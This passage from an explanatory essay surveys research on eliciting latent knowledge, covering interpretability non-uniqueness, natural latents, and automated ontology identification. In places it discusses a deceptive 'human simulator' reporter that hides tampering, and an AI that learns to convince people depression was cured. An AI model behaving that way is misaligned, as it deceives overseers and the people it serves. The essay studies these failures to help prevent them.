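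These networks are tiny, and the problem might be less severe in real models. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations, and real models learn many tasks. But the problem persisted in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid parts. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

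They consider the possibility that uniqueness doesn't matter. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, they may not care whether another would do equally well. Physicists can describe the same motion with two formulations of mechanics that posit different underlying quantities, and they use whichever is convenient. But this defence is harder to apply to ELK. The two readings of the neuron give the same final output but disagree about an intermediate fact, which is whether the neuron's state means "yes" when only one input is on. In the vault, the video is the final output and the diamond's location is an intermediate fact.

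Christiano and colleagues had raised the same issue about interpretability in 2021. They asked how complex interpretations would have to become, and how researchers or their tools would decide which were correct. If a single neuron represented the diamond, finding it would be fairly easy, though researchers would still have to rule out a neuron that represented "a person thinks the diamond is there". In the hard cases, the human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, possibly more complicated than the predictor itself. An interpretation that complex can contain the structure researchers hope to see even if the network does not.

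Researchers would have to choose by checking whether interpretations of different parts fit together and judging which ones seem to invent the concept from scratch. Christiano and colleagues think that writing these checks down in full would give a plausible solution to ELK, because developers could use them to train a reporter. The counts from Méloux and colleagues suggest that the checks used in 2025 fell far short of this.

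### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell asked when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They imagined two agents, Alice and Bob, who learn models of the same environment. The agents assign the same probabilities to two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with completely different latent variables.

Each agent's latent variables must account for the whole relationship between X₁ and X₂. Once Bob knows the values of his own latent variables, learning X₁ should tell him nothing more about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*. Alice's latent variable, L, is a *natural latent* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either observable alone is enough to work it out:

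```
mediation:   P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)
redundancy:  L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)
```

If Alice's variable L is a natural latent, it must be a function of Bob's latent variables, whatever those are. Bob's variables account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and that includes L, because X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent variable has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. A variable of Alice's that can be translated from every model Bob might have must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

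Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone picks a coin and flips it in two batches of ten, and Alice's latent variable is the kind of coin. The batches are independent given the kind, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy very nearly holds, because ten flips almost always reveal the kind. On average, they reduce the uncertainty about it from one bit to about 0.003 bits.

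Bob might never have thought about kinds of coin, and his model might instead describe how the metal is distributed inside each one. If his variables fully explain why the two batches tend to agree, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows their values has, on average, at most about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the kind. In the approximate version of the theorem, the errors in the conditions add up, so a small failure of redundancy causes only a small failure of translation.

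Wentworth and Lorell's own worked example uses a coin that could have any bias between zero and one, all equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, and the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result. (Calculating it directly gives about 0.04.)

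They describe the bias of a die as only approximately natural over two batches of 500 rolls. Each batch gives about the same estimate, but no number of rolls determines the bias exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to work out from one batch, but the rounded value explains less of the agreement between the two. Another of their examples is the temperature of a gas. Any reasonably large region gives almost the same reading, and distant regions have little else in common.

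They also suggest why different minds might form these variables without communicating. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the relationship between the observables, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it. Some evidence indicates that concepts do converge. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning, and engineers can often merge parts of separately trained neural networks. But this evidence comes from humans and today's networks, and ARC is worried about predictors that resemble neither.

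### Is the diamond's presence a natural latent?

The diamond's presence is ordinarily close to being a natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are pictures from two cameras on opposite sides of the pedestal. Each picture shows whether the diamond is there, so redundancy holds. Mediation is harder to satisfy because the pictures also share the lighting and anyone who walks past. The natural latent would have to include all of that, with the diamond as only one part.

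The redundancy condition causes a deeper problem. If the diamond's presence is natural over the two pictures, then anyone, including the owners, can work it out from either picture, so the human simulator will get it right too. Applied to the camera footage, the theorem guarantees a translation only for facts on which the two reporters already agree.

In the earlier example of a hidden theft, even someone who has watched the footage and knows the predictor's probabilities, 90% and 10%, still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. The redundancy condition therefore fails badly, and the guarantee no longer holds. The other main condition also fails when people's forecasts are poor, as in the example of the innocuous-looking memory operation, where people and the predictor disagreed widely about how often the diamond would look safe.

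A builder could instead choose as observables how the diamond would feel to someone who picked it up (X₁) and what it would weigh on a scale (X₂). The diamond's presence might be close to natural over these two, even when nobody does either check. If the predictor has latent variables that explain why the checks would agree, those variables would determine whether the diamond is there. This looks more promising, but it requires people and the predictor to agree on how the checks would turn out, including in cases of tampering. It would also fail on a fake with the right weight and feel.

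Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a function exists. It puts no limit on the function's length or running time, so the translation could be far more complex than a human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to figure out which words refer to which natural latents, and that this is hard. Their result gives good reason to think that translations exist for many everyday concepts in everyday situations, but much less reason to think so for the situations in which the owners would need a reporter.

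### Would anyone recognise the right translation?

*Implications of automated ontology identification* (Flint, Shimi and Miles, 2022) questions whether any automatic method could find the correct translation from a finite set of easy examples. The examples in ELK are deliberately mundane. They record people's answers to factual questions, not their values. But people revise their concepts when they meet something new enough, and how they revise them seems to depend on what they value.

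Suppose a machine has replaced a diamond atom by atom with identical carbon. A jeweller might say it's the same diamond for every purpose that matters, while someone who inherited it from a grandmother might say the diamond is gone. The two would have given identical answers in all the ordinary cases. A method that predicted both of their answers in this case would need information about their values, and Flint, Shimi and Miles ask where that information could have come from.

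One reader answered that it came from assuming a true boundary between "yes" and "no". Without such a boundary, the method would have no correct answer to find, and a guarantee of safety would make no sense. But a boundary covering every possible case would be a complete version of people's intuitions about diamonds, and completing them was the hard part. A more modest reply is that the boundary doesn't have to cover every case. The method could decline to answer about the atom-by-atom replacement and still answer about an ordinary theft. ARC takes the same approach when it restricts itself to narrow elicitation.

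Another reader of *Implications of automated ontology identification* thought a simpler argument was enough. Two settings could have the same labelled examples, and everything else available to the method could also be the same, but the correct answer to some new question could be "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Extrapolating from the examples adds no information, so the method can't tell which setting it is in. If it must never wrongly say "yes", it has to say "no" in both.

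With no further assumptions, this applies to every new question. Suppose there are ten possible cases and people have labelled eight of them. The other two can be labelled in four ways, and each case is labelled "yes" in two of these and "no" in the other two. A perfectly cautious method would therefore decline to label either case. In the vault example, it would reject every plan that wasn't already in the training data.

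Under this argument, a correct translation could still be found, but any guarantee of finding one must depend on something besides the labels, such as an assumption that some ways of extending them are more likely than others. The usual assumption is that simpler extensions are more likely, but another reader pointed out that this has the same problem with very large predictors as the size penalty.

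People can work out what others mean from very little evidence, and Demski inferred that they must have prior knowledge that helps them. Giving an AI the same knowledge would be useful. But people acquired it by dealing with other people, whose ontologies are much like their own, so it may not help them recognise a diamond in the variables of an alien predictor.

One proposal is to gain such experience gradually, by having interpretability experts study a predictor throughout its training and note when each new concept appears. A reporter would learn to imitate their interpretations. The history of a word can settle what it refers to. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and others have passed the name on. Similarly, a group of neurons is easier to interpret for someone who watched it form while the network was learning to recognise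 cats. The reporter would copy the experts' systematic mistakes, and the experts would still have to choose between competing interpretations at the start, though the network would be simpler then. The plan could also fail if the predictor abruptly replaced its old concepts with new ones.

Demski suggested judging a translation by whether people have reason to trust it. His example was depression, which many psychologists believe is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, without a single hidden cause. An AI might model all these links in detail and have no variable for depression, while the people it serves think of depression as one thing and want to be rid of it. They could still come to believe that the AI's estimates of depression are more accurate than their own. Demski stressed that the estimates should match the *true* value, as people understand it. If developers trained the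 AI to match people's own estimates instead, it would learn to convince everyone that depression had been cured.

People already trust experts in this way. Demski imagined a psychiatrist with a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. A sensible person might accept this psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own opinion without understanding the theory, partly because the theory has led to better drugs and therapies, and patients can tell whether they feel better. People could come to trust a reporter on similar grounds, but only for thefts that somebody later discovers. The human simulator would be just as reliable on any theft that left visible evidence in the footage.
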